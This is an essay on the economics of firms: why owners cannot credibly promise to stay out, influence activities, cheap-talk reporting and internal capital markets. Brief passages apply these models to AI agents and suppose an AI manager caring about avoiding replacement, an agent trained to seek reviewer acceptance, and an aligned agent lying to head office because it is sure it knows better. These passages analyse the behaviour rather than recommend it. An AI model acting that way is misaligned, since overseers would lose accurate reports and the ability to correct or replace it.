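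Now the car maker buys the business. Coordinating the two companies adds 15 whether or not she takes care. The car maker promises her a share of what her care adds, but it also keeps the accounts, and she expects it to adjust them in its own favor. Let *s* be the share of the 50 that she expects to receive. She takes care only if 50*s* is at least 30, which means *s* must be at least 60%. Otherwise the merged firm gains only the 15 from coordination, which is 5 less than the companies gained apart. A goal-aligned manager would take care whoever got the money, because 50 is more than 30, and the firm would gain 50 − 30 + 15 = 35.

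Her distrust hurts the car maker too. Suppose it promises her 70%. If she believed it, she would take care and come out 5 ahead, and the car maker would get 15 from her care and 15 from coordination, or 30 in all. But once she has taken care, the car maker can adjust the accounts, keep the whole 50 and finish with 65. She can foresee this, so she does nothing and the car maker gets 15. It would do better if it could bind itself to its promise.

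It could instead pay her a salary and send inspectors. If inspection worked perfectly and cost 10, the merged firm would gain 25, which is still more than 20. If inspection cost more than 15, the companies should stay separate.

### How ownership changes a manager's effort

In a 1990 model that Crémer summarizes, the economist Michael Riordan assumes that after a merger the owner controls the accounts used to measure performance, and manipulates them whenever it owes the manager anything. In the example, *s* is then zero, so the manager never takes care. The owner learns more about the business by merging, but it can no longer promise a large reward for exceptional work. This explains why strong incentives are rare inside firms, though the assumption about manipulation is extreme. In the example, an owner that took only 30% would do no harm, because the manager would still expect 70%.

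Riordan was partly criticizing Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who in 1986 had published the first formal answer to Williamson's puzzle. They define a merger by who owns the assets, whereas Riordan defines it by who runs the internal management controls. If a car maker leases a specialized press to an independent supplier, Grossman and Hart would call the two integrated because the car maker owns the press. Riordan would not, because the supplier still runs its own business.

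In Grossman and Hart's model, which involves no falsification, two parties agree to work together, and each then does something that no contract can specify, such as taking care. Afterwards they bargain over whether to go on. Whoever owns the machines controls them if the bargaining fails, so ownership affects what each side can demand.

Suppose the two sides split the gains from agreeing equally. While the manager owns the machines, her care is worth 20 with other customers and 50 with the car maker. She gets the 20 plus half of the remaining 30, or 35 in total, which is enough to make the care worthwhile. After the merger, the car maker can replace her if the talks fail and still get 30 from the care she has already taken. They bargain over only the other 20, and she gets 10. She foresees this and takes no care.

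The car maker may also need to invest, for instance by redesigning its doors around the new handle, and by the same reasoning it will invest more readily if it owns the machines. Grossman and Hart therefore find that merging is better under some conditions and staying separate under others. Ownership can also encourage the wrong kind of effort. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note that taking assets away from someone sometimes improves her incentives, for example by discouraging her from fighting for a larger share.

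Williamson complained that Grossman and Hart had left out the manipulated accounts and neglected machines that he thought central. He also rejected their assumption that a merger lets the owner observe nothing new. He argued that employees of an independent supplier have a common interest in covering up excessive costs, because their firm's profits fall if an auditor disallows them. Employees of a division stand to lose if head office shuts it down for overspending, and those responsible can't take the machines with them when they leave. The other employees therefore have a reason to help the auditor. If he is right, a merged firm should find it easier to check that its managers take care.

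An owner can also do worse by knowing more, as in Crémer's 1995 model of an owner who can see whether a manager is able. Suppose an able manager gets good results nine times in ten if she takes care and five times in ten if she doesn't, and keeping her job is worth 100 to her. A distant owner can't tell whether a bad year means a poor manager, so it replaces any manager who has a bad year. Taking care raises her chance of staying by 40 percentage points, which is worth 40 to her, more than the 30 she loses through the extra effort. If the owner can see her ability, she keeps her job either way and has no reason to take care. The owner could announce that it will dismiss managers after any bad year, but after one, both it and an able manager would prefer to drop the rule.

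A *relational contract* is an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, asked whether such agreements work better inside firms or between them. In their model, the buyer and supplier can both see how good the supplier's product is, but a court cannot. The buyer promises a bonus for good work, and the supplier can rely on it only if breaking the promise would cost the buyer more later than it saves now.

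Ownership changes the buyer's temptation to break its promise. A buyer that owns the supplier can refuse to pay the bonus and still have the handles, while a buyer that doesn't own it must buy them for at least what another customer would pay. Separation also has a drawback, because an independent supplier may spend effort making her product attractive to other customers just to strengthen her bargaining position.

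Suppose the car maker owns the business and promises its manager a bonus of 32 for each year in which she takes care. If it keeps the promise, it earns 50 − 32 + 15 = 33 a year, where 15 is the gain from coordination. If it breaks the promise, it saves 32 once, but she never trusts it again. Suppose the best it can do after that is sell the business for the equivalent of 20 a year. Breaking the promise then costs it 13 a year, which is worth 130 today at an interest rate of 10%, so it pays the bonus. If coordination added only 4, it would earn 22 a year by paying. Breaking the promise would then cost it only 2 a year, or 20 today, so it would keep the 32.

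If coordination added nothing, the merged firm would only copy what the separate companies did, and the car maker would have no future gain to protect. In *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?* (2001), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy conclude that a firm can't reproduce the outcome of an ordinary market sale after bringing it inside, because the temptation to break promises is too great. They point out that this would be trivial if firms could use only contracts that courts enforce, since such contracts cannot, by definition, reproduce payments that depended on things no court could check. Their contribution was to show that promises people keep out of self-interest can't reproduce the market outcome either.

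This supports Williamson on mergers that would bring only a small saving. His argument that one firm should own everything relied on the many mergers of this kind, and in them the buyer has the least reason to keep its word. But in the example a coordination gain of 15 was enough to make the promise believable, so repeated dealing can make selective intervention work when intervening is valuable enough. The promise gets weaker as the bonus gets larger, so Baker and colleagues expect smaller performance payments inside firms than in otherwise similar markets. The promise is also weaker when the buyer places little value on future business, as when the car maker expects to close the plant in a year or two.

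### Why a well-meaning owner is not enough

In all four models, the owner can still act after the contract is signed. Crémer found this feature at the core of every solution to Williamson's puzzle. The terms of pay therefore have to take into account how both sides will behave.

This is true even of something as simple as an audit. Crémer credits a 1997 paper by Fahad Khalil with making him see the issue. In Khalil's model, the owner can audit but can't commit to how often. The contract therefore has to give the owner a reason to audit often enough, which changes the best contract a good deal. In bad conditions the manager produces too much, whereas in the standard theory she produces too little.

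Crémer showed with a 1995 model that good intentions don't remove the problem. He also cites research on industries in which a state-owned firm competes with private ones. Such an industry can serve the public worse than a wholly private one if the state firm, despite its good aims, can't commit to a production plan.

The handle business shows how good intentions can lead someone to break a promise. Suppose the car maker's chief executive cares only about the total benefit to everyone. After the manager has taken care, the executive notices that the 32 set aside for the bonus would do 40 worth of good if spent on a safety project. A conscientious executive might well move the money. The manager expects this and doesn't take care, so there is no 50 to share out. An executive who thought about next year would count the loss of trust and might pay the bonus after all, but she would then be keeping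 the promise out of concern for the future, as the selfish car maker did.

### Companies that promised to stay out

Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, had almost 100,000 employees and annual sales of more than $15 billion. Late in 1980 it bought Houston Oil and Minerals, an exploration company with 1,200 employees and sales of $383 million. Williamson describes how Tenneco agreed to run Houston Oil as an independent subsidiary and offered its exploration staff special salaries, bonuses and benefits.

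The pay package took a long time to settle, and a Tenneco vice president explained that the company had to ensure "internal equity" by applying one standard of pay to everyone. By October 1981 Houston Oil had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its explorers and 19% of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit. Many of those who left went to independent producers, which could offer them stock options and royalties on the oil they found.

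Tenneco seems to have broken its promise out of fairness to its other employees rather than greed. Rivals were offering good money, so the case doesn't show how many people would have left anyway. In Williamson's thought experiment, the value lies in machines that the buyer can keep, whereas much of what Tenneco had bought was the skill of geologists, who could quit.

Some buyers avoid having to make the promise by buying only part of a company. In 1982 Ramtek, a maker of computer peripherals, invested $2 million in Digital Productions, a small company with a lead in graphics software, instead of developing the software itself or buying the whole company. *Business Week*, quoted by Williamson, counted 30 such deals in 1980 and 140 in 1983. General Motors bought only 11% of the small company Teknowledge, saying that an outright purchase would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg". An owner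 of 11% can't reset a manager's pay, so the manager doesn't have to rely on the owner's promise to leave it alone.

Managers can also try to bring market incentives into a company they already run. The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon's share of the world market fell from 15% in 1979 to 7% at the end of 1987. In 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, introduced the "spaghetti organization", replacing much of the hierarchy with projects and teams that made many of their own decisions. The change quickly revived some forgotten development projects, and the resulting products essentially saved the company from bankruptcy. But around 1996 Oticon moved to a more conventional matrix structure, in which staff typically answer to both a project and a department.

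Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, argues that Oticon's top managers kept stepping into decisions they claimed to have delegated, and that this badly damaged motivation. In his account, a firm's employees only borrow their decision rights from top managers or shareholders, who can take them back at any time. Oticon's internal market was therefore a simulation, however sincerely Kolind meant it.

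Foss relied mostly on newspaper articles and earlier studies, and on interviews with Kolind and the head of personnel in 2000. Few employees from 1991 remained, and he had trouble finding those who had left. He thinks that outside events and changes in strategy don't plausibly explain the reversal, but he set out mainly to develop one interpretation, so he is hardly a neutral judge. The experiment also did a lot of good for about five years, which one might not expect if staff had seen through the promise from the start.

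Google tried something similar in 2010. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, quotes a *TechCrunch* report about "autonomous units" that could run like independent startups, with almost no approvals from headquarters. Google would act as a holding company and supply legal help, office space and travel arrangements. Insiders were doubtful, and the reporter thought that big-company bureaucracy almost always returns after such promises. The economist Scott Masten commented, "This time will be different. We promise." Klein wrote when the policy was new, so his post shows that people doubted the promise but not whether Google kept it.

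Customers may doubt such promises too. *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein, 2006) describes how the brewer Molson Coors tried hard to hide that it made Blue Moon, which it sold as a small-scale craft beer. McDonald's owned most of the restaurant chain Chipotle before the chain sold shares to the public, and Klein thinks Chipotle's customers would have seen it as tainted if they had known. He takes this to mean that customers don't believe large parent companies leave small subsidiaries alone, but customers might equally just dislike large companies.

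More recent evidence points the other way. In a newsletter post, *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss describes a study he did with Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock at a large European financial company. They twice surveyed 528 local units of departments such as IT and personnel in 13 countries. Units carried out head office's strategy better in departments where staff saw head office intervening often. Foss suggests that frequent intervention makes clear what head office wants, while rare intervention can leave people unsure.

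That counts against the view that intervention always does harm. But the study measured how well units carried out head office's plans, which is weak evidence about whether they came up with good ideas of their own or how hard they worked on anything else. These departments were also parts of one company, not businesses that an owner-manager had sold. Even so, the study suggests that staying out is sometimes the wrong aim.

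### Holding on to authority at a price

The owners in these models would gladly give up some power if they could do so credibly. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, ran an experiment that gave people a way to do this. In each round, a principal and an agent had to settle on one of 36 cards. One card paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and each got a smaller amount from the other's best card. A card that both could see paid 10 each, and the rest paid nothing. Both players could spend points on search to raise their chance of learning what every card was worth.

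The principal began with the right to choose the card and could give that right to the agent before either of them searched. The principal could not take it back during that round. Having the right gave the agent a reason to search harder, because he could then pick his own favourite card if he found it.

When the agent's favourite paid the principal only 20, principals did better to keep the right to decide, and they gave it away only 14 to 16% of the time. When the agent's favourite paid them 35, principals who cared only about their earnings should always have given the right away. Principals did so in 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in another, where the agent had less to gain from the principal's favourite. Those who delegated earned 30.4% more in the first version and 44.5% more in the second.

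Principals chose whether to delegate, so some of that gap could come from differences between those who did and those who didn't. Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they thought the agent would search. Based on those answers, principals who kept control would have earned more by giving it up in 68% of cases in the first version and 92% in the second. Practice helped only somewhat. In a 50-round variant that made delegating more profitable, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

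The researchers' best explanation is that people hate being overruled. When a principal had delegated and the agent chose the agent's favourite option, she earned the same whether or not she had found her own favourite. Yet she was less likely to delegate in the next round if she had found it and been overruled than if she had learned nothing. She may have regretted delegating, though the choice looked foolish only afterwards. Players in control also searched harder than was profitable, while 30 to 50% of those without control didn't search at all, although a little searching would nearly always have raised their earnings.

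Most of the 504 participants were students in Zurich, who played for modest sums with partners who changed each round, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a chief executive with a reputation to protect. But the experiment does separate being unable to make a binding promise from choosing not to, which is hard to do in a company. The principals could bind themselves and would usually have gained by it, but most of the time they didn't.

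### When nobody has a private stake

All four models depend on the manager having something of her own to gain or lose. In Riordan's model, the owner can take all the money and a goal-aligned manager will still take care, because she doesn't mind who receives it. The split that Grossman and Hart's parties bargain over doesn't matter to people who value the same outcomes. Crémer's manager stops trying because her job is safe, but a goal-aligned manager wasn't working to keep her job. Baker and colleagues' bonus becomes unnecessary, and so does the promise to pay it. A goal-aligned manager would still count the 30 that care costs her, since her trouble is a real cost, and if care cost 60 she would rightly skip it. For an AI manager, that cost might be mostly computing time that the firm pays for anyway.

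The four models also show how much alignment a firm needs. Let *w* be the weight the manager gives to money that goes to the firm, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she values it as much as her own. She takes care if 50*s* + 50(1 − *s*)*w* is at least 30. If she expects to keep nothing, *w* has to be at least 0.6. If she expects to keep 40%, then 20 + 30*w* must reach 30, so *w* has to be at least a third. Fairly loyal managers would therefore do most of what is worth doing even under an owner they distrusted, but they would skip work with a small net gain. If care added 31 instead of 50 and the manager expected to keep nothing, *w* would have to be about 0.97.

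An AI manager could also reintroduce a private stake. If it cared about avoiding replacement as well as about the firm, it would be in the position of Crémer's manager, who tries hard only when her job depends on it.

In the authority experiment, a pair that cared only about their total would hardly mind who decided. Delegation was worthwhile in two versions. In the first, either player's favourite card gave the pair 75 points. In the second, the agent's favourite gave them 75 and the principal's gave 60, so both would want the agent's card. The dislike of being overruled is a private interest, and anyone without it would give up authority whenever that helped. A human owner with an all-AI staff might still hold on to authority. This would do less harm than in the experiment, because staff who shared the owner's goals would keep searching even without the final say, but the owner would still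 sometimes choose worse than the staff would have.

That leaves honest mistakes, which Williamson expected even the best-intentioned managers to make. Suppose an intervention gains 15 when head office judges the situation correctly and loses 25 when it doesn't. Head office has to be right at least 62.5% of the time to break even. If it is right half the time, each intervention loses 5 on average. But if it thinks it is right 80% of the time, it expects each one to gain 7 and keeps intervening.

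A shared goal reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A manager who shares head office's goal has no reason to stay quiet when she sees that an order is a mistake, and if head office knows she shares its goal, it has no reason to suspect her of protecting her own position. But head office may still trust its own judgment over hers, and neither can correct a mistake that both make. Two copies of one AI model might make the same mistakes more often than two people would. Separately, there is a limit to how much head office can know about its units, however loyal everyone is.

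Promises to outsiders also remain a problem. Crémer's state-owned firm was hurt by its inability to commit itself because its private competitors reacted to what they expected it to do. An independent supplier deciding whether to build machinery for a car maker whose staff shared its goals would still have to consider whether the car maker would cut the price it paid once the machinery was in place, since the staff might all agree that it should.

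## Influence activities

After the car maker buys the door-handle business, the manager's pay, budget and job depend on decisions at head office. She may work less, as in the models above, but she may also try to change those decisions. She can write reports that flatter her division, befriend the people who approve spending, and collect arguments against anyone who wants part of her budget, none of which improves the handles.

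Economists use the term *influence activities* for the time and effort that people in an organization spend swaying decisions in their own favor. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modelled these activities in a 1988 paper on promotions, and used them to explain the limits of firms in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), edited by Alt and Shepsle. They argued that a firm's distinguishing feature is a central authority with wide freedom to intervene, and that people try to get such an authority to intervene on their behalf.

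*Influence costs* are what an organization loses because of influence activities. Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, each produce 100 a year and want the same promotion. If each spends a tenth of the year polishing credentials, the firm loses 20 of output. If the firm then promotes the wrong person because of those credentials and loses another 15, the total is 35. The firm could instead promote whoever has worked there longest. Nobody would gain by polishing credentials, but the firm would sometimes promote the worse candidate. If it loses 12 on average that way, the rule is worth having, but the 12 is still an influence cost because the firm accepts it only to stop the polishing. Milgrom and Roberts count all of these losses: the wasted effort, the bad decisions and the cost of rules meant to prevent them.

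They distinguish influence costs from the harm a bad boss does. Executives may interfere because they feel they are paid to manage, or because they want a protégé to get a job. A firm can reduce that harm by appointing honest and able people. But influence costs arise even under an incorruptible boss who intervenes only for good reasons.

### Why head office listens

Milgrom and Roberts assume that, wherever they can, firms announce that they will ignore lobbying and punish anyone who tries it. Often they can't, because the people who know most about a decision are also the people it affects. The manager of the handle division knows better than anyone whether her presses need replacing, but she also benefits from new presses.

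Suppose a manager spends a week on a report asking head office for new presses, and the report shows that one press is about to fail. The week is already gone, and replacing the press now would save money, so head office acts on the report even if it had said it would ignore such requests. The manager foresees this, so she writes reports even in years when the presses are fine.

Promotions work the same way. The firm wants to motivate its engineers by promising the job to whoever produces most. At the end of the year Anna has produced more, but Ben's training suits the new job better, so the firm gains by choosing Ben. The next year, all the engineers take courses to improve their own chances of promotion. Crémer includes this among the answers to Williamson's puzzle because it is a commitment problem.

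Some organizations respond by limiting what the center can give away. Milgrom and Roberts describe universities that make each school fund itself from its own revenue. Professors still complain that colleagues in another school earn more, but they gain little by it because the university can't easily move the money. Japanese firms, in their account, instead reduced how much employees had to gain or lose. They offered key staff lifetime employment, kept pay differences within an age group small and promoted largely by seniority. Employees could then take part in decisions with little reason to distort them. Such policies also have drawbacks, such as weaker managers and useful transfers that never happen.

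A boundary between two companies limits lobbying too. While the handle maker was independent, its manager couldn't ask the car maker for a bigger budget, and the car maker's engine plant had no say over her pay. The merger makes both possible. Milgrom and Roberts expect influence costs to rise as central authority covers more activities, so these costs are tied more directly to size than Williamson's four promises are. It is less clear how fast they rise. If each division can complain by citing any other division's pay, five divisions have 20 possible complaints and ten have 90, so lobbying could grow faster than the firm. A head office that set pay by a fixed formula would hear far fewer complaints.

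### Units in decline

People lobby harder when they have more to lose. In *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) argue that the prospect of decline and layoffs adds influence costs in a company with several units. They expect those costs to be smaller, or absent, in a company with only one line of business.

Suppose a company makes trucks and motorcycles, and saves 6 a year by buying parts for both together. While motorcycle sales are growing, lobbying by that division costs the company 2, so it should keep the division. Then sales fall and layoffs become likely. The motorcycle managers argue for a share of the truck profits to get through the slump, the truck managers spend time opposing them, and the cost rises to 10. Selling the division at a fair price would now lose the 6 but save the 10, because under an owner that makes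 only motorcycles, the managers would have no truck profits to ask for.

This helps explain why companies tend to sell units that are doing badly, even though that might seem like the wrong time to sell. But a company may also sell a weak unit because it needs cash or because the buyer knows the business better, and we can't tell from the sale alone which reason mattered.

Milgrom and Roberts examine Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil more closely than any other case. They suggest two possible explanations. Tenneco's executives may have seen a chance to cut generous pay and disbelieved warnings of disaster. Or staff in other divisions may have wanted Houston's bonuses, which made an exception for Houston hard to defend. Only the second explanation involves lobbying, and the Tenneco executive's remark about "internal equity" fits it, but the case contains no record of anyone lobbying.

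Their other illustrations are familiar practices and episodes, not measurements of how much time managers spend on politics or what it costs. One suggests that the problem is mild in firms. They quote George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, complaining that nobody in Washington ever gives up an argument. "It's not like running a company or even a university," he said.

### How a small bias spoils a report

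Lobbying also makes it hard for head office to believe what it hears. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed adviser can credibly tell a decision maker who wants something slightly different. The adviser can send any message without direct penalty, and nobody can check it. Part of the original proof was wrong, but Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

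Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) apply the model to a manager who enjoys running a large business and so wants to invest more than the business warrants. In the example, the right investment is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. Head office wants to invest that amount, and the manager always wants to invest 10 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the investment it wants and the actual investment, so a difference of 20 is four times as bad as a difference of 10.

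If head office believed exact figures, a manager whose division warranted 50 would report 60. Head office would learn to subtract 10, and she would learn to report 70. Head office therefore can't rely on exact figures, though a vague statement can still be credible.

Suppose she says only "low" or "high", and head office takes these to mean below and above 30. It then invests the middle of the range she names, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If her division warrants 25, she wants 35, which is closer to 15, so she truthfully says "low". If it warrants 35, she wants 45, which is closer to 65, so she truthfully says "high". If it warrants exactly 30, she wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so she doesn't mind which word she uses.

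A third word would not work. For the manager to be truthful at every boundary, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times her bias, or 40 here. Three ranges would need at least 0 + 40 + 80 = 120, and there are only 100. In general, if *b* is the bias as a fraction of the whole range, the most messages that head office can credibly tell apart is the smallest whole number not below

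−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*).

The table applies this to four managers. The last two columns give head office's average loss when it decides after listening to the manager and when it lets her decide.

| Manager's bias | *b* | Most messages | Widest range | Loss if head office decides | Loss if manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 1 | 100 | 833 | 900 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 70 | 308 | 100 |
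| 5 | 0.05 | 3 | 53 | 159 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 7 | 26 | 33 | 1 |

With a bias of 30, or any bias of 25 or more, the manager's single message gives head office no information. As the bias shrinks toward zero, the number of distinct messages grows without limit, but slowly. A manager who wants just 1 more than head office can send only seven, and the top one covers about a quarter of the range. The loss falls much faster, from 833 with one message to 33 with seven, so a small bias reduces the precision of reports more than it harms the decisions based on them.

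If the manager's bias is 10, head office would do better to let her decide, and she would prefer that too. If head office instead keeps the final say and promises to invest whatever she asks for, the promise fails for the same reason as the promise to ignore lobbying. When she asks for 60, head office knows that the right amount is 50 and wants to invest that.

Better communication technology would not resolve the conflict of interest, since messages in the model already take no time or effort to send. The same goes for the speed at which AI agents can exchange information, which Hadfield and Koh emphasize. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, even found that a small chance of garbled messages usually makes both sides better off. With a bias of 10, garbling one message in 126 lets the manager send three distinct messages and cuts head office's loss from 308 to 300. When head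 office hears a low figure, it allows for the chance of an error and invests a little more. That is closer to what the manager wants, so she has less reason to exaggerate.

The model may overstate the loss in complicated businesses. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study a decision with many possible actions and much uncertainty. They find an efficient equilibrium in which the adviser's information is used, but the outcome is exactly what she would have chosen with full authority. One explanation is that head office can correct for her bias only if it knows what a different choice would do.

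### Staff who share a goal

A manager with no bias reports 50, and head office invests 50. The other influence costs also disappear. Anna would point out that Ben suits the job better, and the motorcycle managers would recommend closing their own division if the money did more good in trucks. The firm could also drop the seniority rule and the separate budgets, which it needed only to contain lobbying. Even nearly aligned agents would bring most of the gain, as the manager with a bias of 1 does. But a firm could still receive distorted reports from agents that have the same goal, or appear to have it.

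One reason is that decision makers often don't know what the people informing them want, whereas head office in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the manager's bias exactly. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces for information about military spending. Congress can't separate concern for national security from rivalry between the services and officers' career ambitions, so it can't tell how much to discount each request.

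Blume and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which the decision maker is unsure whether the adviser is biased. In some equilibria, an unbiased adviser can reveal the exact truth, but only when the right figure is low enough. A manager who wants a bigger budget has no reason to claim that her division needs little, so head office can believe a low figure. A high figure might come from a loyal manager with an excellent project or from an empire builder, so the doubt does the most harm to loyal managers whose projects deserve the most money.

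A different problem arises when agents earn credit for getting head office to adopt their proposals, because they then want adoption whether or not a proposal is good. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) state that, in every equilibrium, such advisers are indifferent among all the messages they ever send. If "excellent" made adoption more likely than "fair" did, the agent would always say "excellent", and head office would learn nothing from the word.

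Suppose a good proposal gains 20 and a bad one loses 30. If 70% of proposals are good, a head office that learns nothing from the agent's reports adopts every proposal and gains an average of 14 − 9 = 5 on each, while honest reports would let it gain 14. If half are good, adopting every proposal would lose an average of 5, so it rejects them all and misses the average gain of 10 that honest reports would allow. As with the battery and paint projects, using copies of one model would not help. An AI agent could also accidentally acquire a motive to get its proposals accepted, good or bad, if its training rewarded it whenever a reviewer accepted its work.

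The rule for assigning credit affects how honestly agents report. An agent that gets the same credit for either of two designs gains no credit by lying about which is better. An agent that gains when a proposal succeeds and loses when it fails has a reason to be honest about every proposal. But results come late, and it is often hard to tell which proposal caused them.

Agents graded on whether their proposals are adopted also have a reason to propose whatever head office already likes. In a laboratory experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, experts pandered to decision makers, who only partly discounted the advice. Chung and Harbaugh concluded that making experts' incentives transparent can improve communication but does not necessarily make their advice unbiased. People in a laboratory may be poor guides to how software behaves, but most participants had a limited dislike of lying, which should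 have made them more honest than the basic theory assumes.

Agents can also share a goal, know that they share it, and still disagree about the facts. Suppose a manager and head office both want the best investment for the firm but read the market differently. Whatever the sales figures show, she would invest 10 more than head office would, and both know this. If she reports the figures accurately, head office will invest 10 less than she thinks is best, so she has the same reason to exaggerate as the empire builder, though she wants nothing for herself.

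Unlike the empire builder, she might change her mind, or head office's, if the two compared their reasoning. Copies of one AI model at first interpret evidence the same way, so they should disagree less often, at least until they specialize. An agent that refused to lie for any reason would also report the figures accurately and let head office decide. A shared goal does not produce that refusal, and it can even lead an agent to lie when the agent is sure it knows better.

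Comparing reasoning takes time, however. *Not so cheap talk* (Hertel and Smith, 2009) models an adviser and an advisee who want the same thing, except that the adviser finds complex messages harder to send than simple ones. Such an adviser may leave out something important without wanting to mislead.

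## Conflict between divisions over budgets and prices

A company that makes one product can organize itself by function, with separate departments for buying, manufacturing and sales. This works badly once it makes several products. If it sells both explosives and paint, its sales staff have to serve quarry owners and decorators, nobody below the chief executive is responsible for the profit on paint, and the chief executive has to settle every dispute between departments. The business historian Alfred Chandler described how Du Pont faced this problem after it expanded from explosives into other chemical products. In the 1920s Du Pont reorganized as a multidivisional firm, in which each division ran a whole business and head office judged the results.

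Williamson thought the multidivisional form did more than reduce the chief executive's workload. Once division managers make the daily decisions, head office can concentrate on checking their results and moving money to whichever division will use it best. Economists call this an *internal capital market*. Outside investors also move money between businesses, but head office can inspect a division's accounts at any time and replace the manager if it is dissatisfied. Canbäck found that the published research fits Williamson's claim, in that large multidivisional firms seem to do better than large firms organized by function.

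Divisions of the same company can come into conflict because they compete for the same investment money, have to settle prices when they buy from one another, and may share a brand that one of them can damage. They also have some interests in common. De Motta and Ortega point out in *Incentives, Capital Budgeting, and Organizational Structure* that the company's total profit determines how much money there is to divide.

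### Paying a manager in capital

Suppose a company has 20 left to invest. The money would bring in 28 in its truck division or 24 in its motorcycle division. Head office ought to choose trucks, and even a selfish chief executive has no obvious reason to do otherwise. She may want to run a large company, but for any given budget she should prefer a more valuable one.

Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, explain why she might choose motorcycles anyway. In their model, division managers enjoy running a productive business, and they can spend their time on the work or on polishing their résumés, for instance by accepting needless speaking engagements. A better résumé brings better outside offers, which force the chief executive to pay more to keep the manager. Managers of weak divisions do more of this because their businesses lose less output when they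 neglect the work, and because a small budget gives them less reason to stay.

This alone wouldn't misdirect any investment, because the chief executive could match the outside offer in cash. Suppose the motorcycle manager needs something worth another 1.2 to stay, and she values her division's output at 5% of its worth in money. Giving her division the 20 would satisfy her, because she would value its output of 24 at 1.2. But the company would lose 4 in output, so the shareholders would rather pay her the 1.2 in cash.

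If the chief executive also values output at 5%, she loses only 0.2 from the 4 of lost output. Paying the cash would leave her worse off by the full 1.2, because it would come from an operating budget that she could otherwise spend on things she enjoys, such as travel, so she moves the capital instead. The truck manager loses 1.4 by the same measure, but he likes running a strong division enough to stay.

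The size of the distortion depends on γ, the weight a division manager puts on output, and φ, the weight the chief executive puts on it. She shifts money from trucks to motorcycles at most until the next unit invested in trucks would bring in 1 + γ/φ times as much as in motorcycles. If both weights are 5%, that ratio can reach 2, which is a serious waste. If she owned the whole company and γ were still 5%, φ would be 1 and the ratio could not exceed 1.05.

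If the truck division were also weak, its manager would be about to leave too. The chief executive would then have to pay him 1.4 to save 1.2, so she would leave investment unchanged and pay both managers in cash. Scharfstein and Stein therefore expect misallocation to be worst in companies with very unequal divisions and a chief executive who has little stake in the results.

The problem can spread between divisions. The manager of a middling division may be content to work until he expects the manager of another division to lobby successfully for part of his budget. He then polishes his own résumé in self-defence, and both managers end up worse off than if neither had started. Splitting the company prevents this spread. The manager of a very weak division may still polish her résumé, but her new chief executive has no other division to take capital from and has to pay her in cash.

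Scharfstein and Stein argue that their result would hold even if investors could stop a chief executive from spending the operating budget on herself, because she only needs some reason to keep cash pay down. If she plans to sell shares soon, for example, lower pay raises the reported profits and so the share price. They admit that managers in a thriving industry may find outside offers easier to get, and that this effect, if strong enough, would reverse their result. They also leave out whatever benefits made the company combine the two divisions.

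### Paying for cooperation

A company can also misplace investment even when its head office serves the shareholders faithfully. In *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000), each of two divisions chooses between an investment that helps the whole company and one that mainly helps itself. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses Gucci's handbags and perfumes as an example. Both lines gain if both protect the brand, but either can make a quick profit by lowering its own quality.

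Suppose the perfume manager would gain 10 from a cheap scent that sells on the brand's reputation, and 7 from a good one. The cheap scent would cost the rest of the company 30. Head office can't forbid it because its power over the managers is limited, but it can move investment from handbags to perfume. This loses 8 in handbag profit but raises the manager's gain from the good scent to 11, so he chooses the good scent. The company is better off, even though the money went to the less profitable division.

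Divisions are more tempted to act alone when they differ a lot in their resources or opportunities. Rajan and colleagues therefore predict that money will go toward the best opportunities when divisions are similar, but may go toward the worst when they are very unequal. Scharfstein and Stein make much the same prediction about inequality, so evidence on inequality alone can't separate the two explanations. Evidence on the chief executive's own stake can, because that stake matters in Scharfstein and Stein's model but has no role in the other.

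### Do companies really misdirect money?

Rajan and colleagues tested their prediction on 108,050 observations of American companies between 1979 and 1993, each covering one line of business in one company in one year. They compared lines of business inside diversified companies with independent companies in the same industries. Diversified companies invested relatively more in weak industries and less in strong ones, and the pattern was clearest in companies whose lines of business differed most.

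Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, found that misallocation was worse in conglomerates whose top managers owned little of the company, as he and Stein would expect. Of the 165 conglomerates in his sample, only 53 were still diversified and independent by 1994. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one core business, and their investment had become more like that of stand-alone companies. Buyers had acquired nearly all of the rest.

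Judith Chevalier objected that a conglomerate's division may differ from an independent company in ways that researchers can't see. A paint division that supplies its own parent's car plants may have good reason to invest differently from an ordinary paint company. Scharfstein and Stein answered with research by Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and Scharfstein, who followed the same divisions before and after their parents spun them off. The divisions' investment responded much less to their industry's prospects while they belonged to a conglomerate. This is better evidence because it compares each division with itself. But companies choose which divisions to spin off and when, and may do so just as a division's needs are changing.

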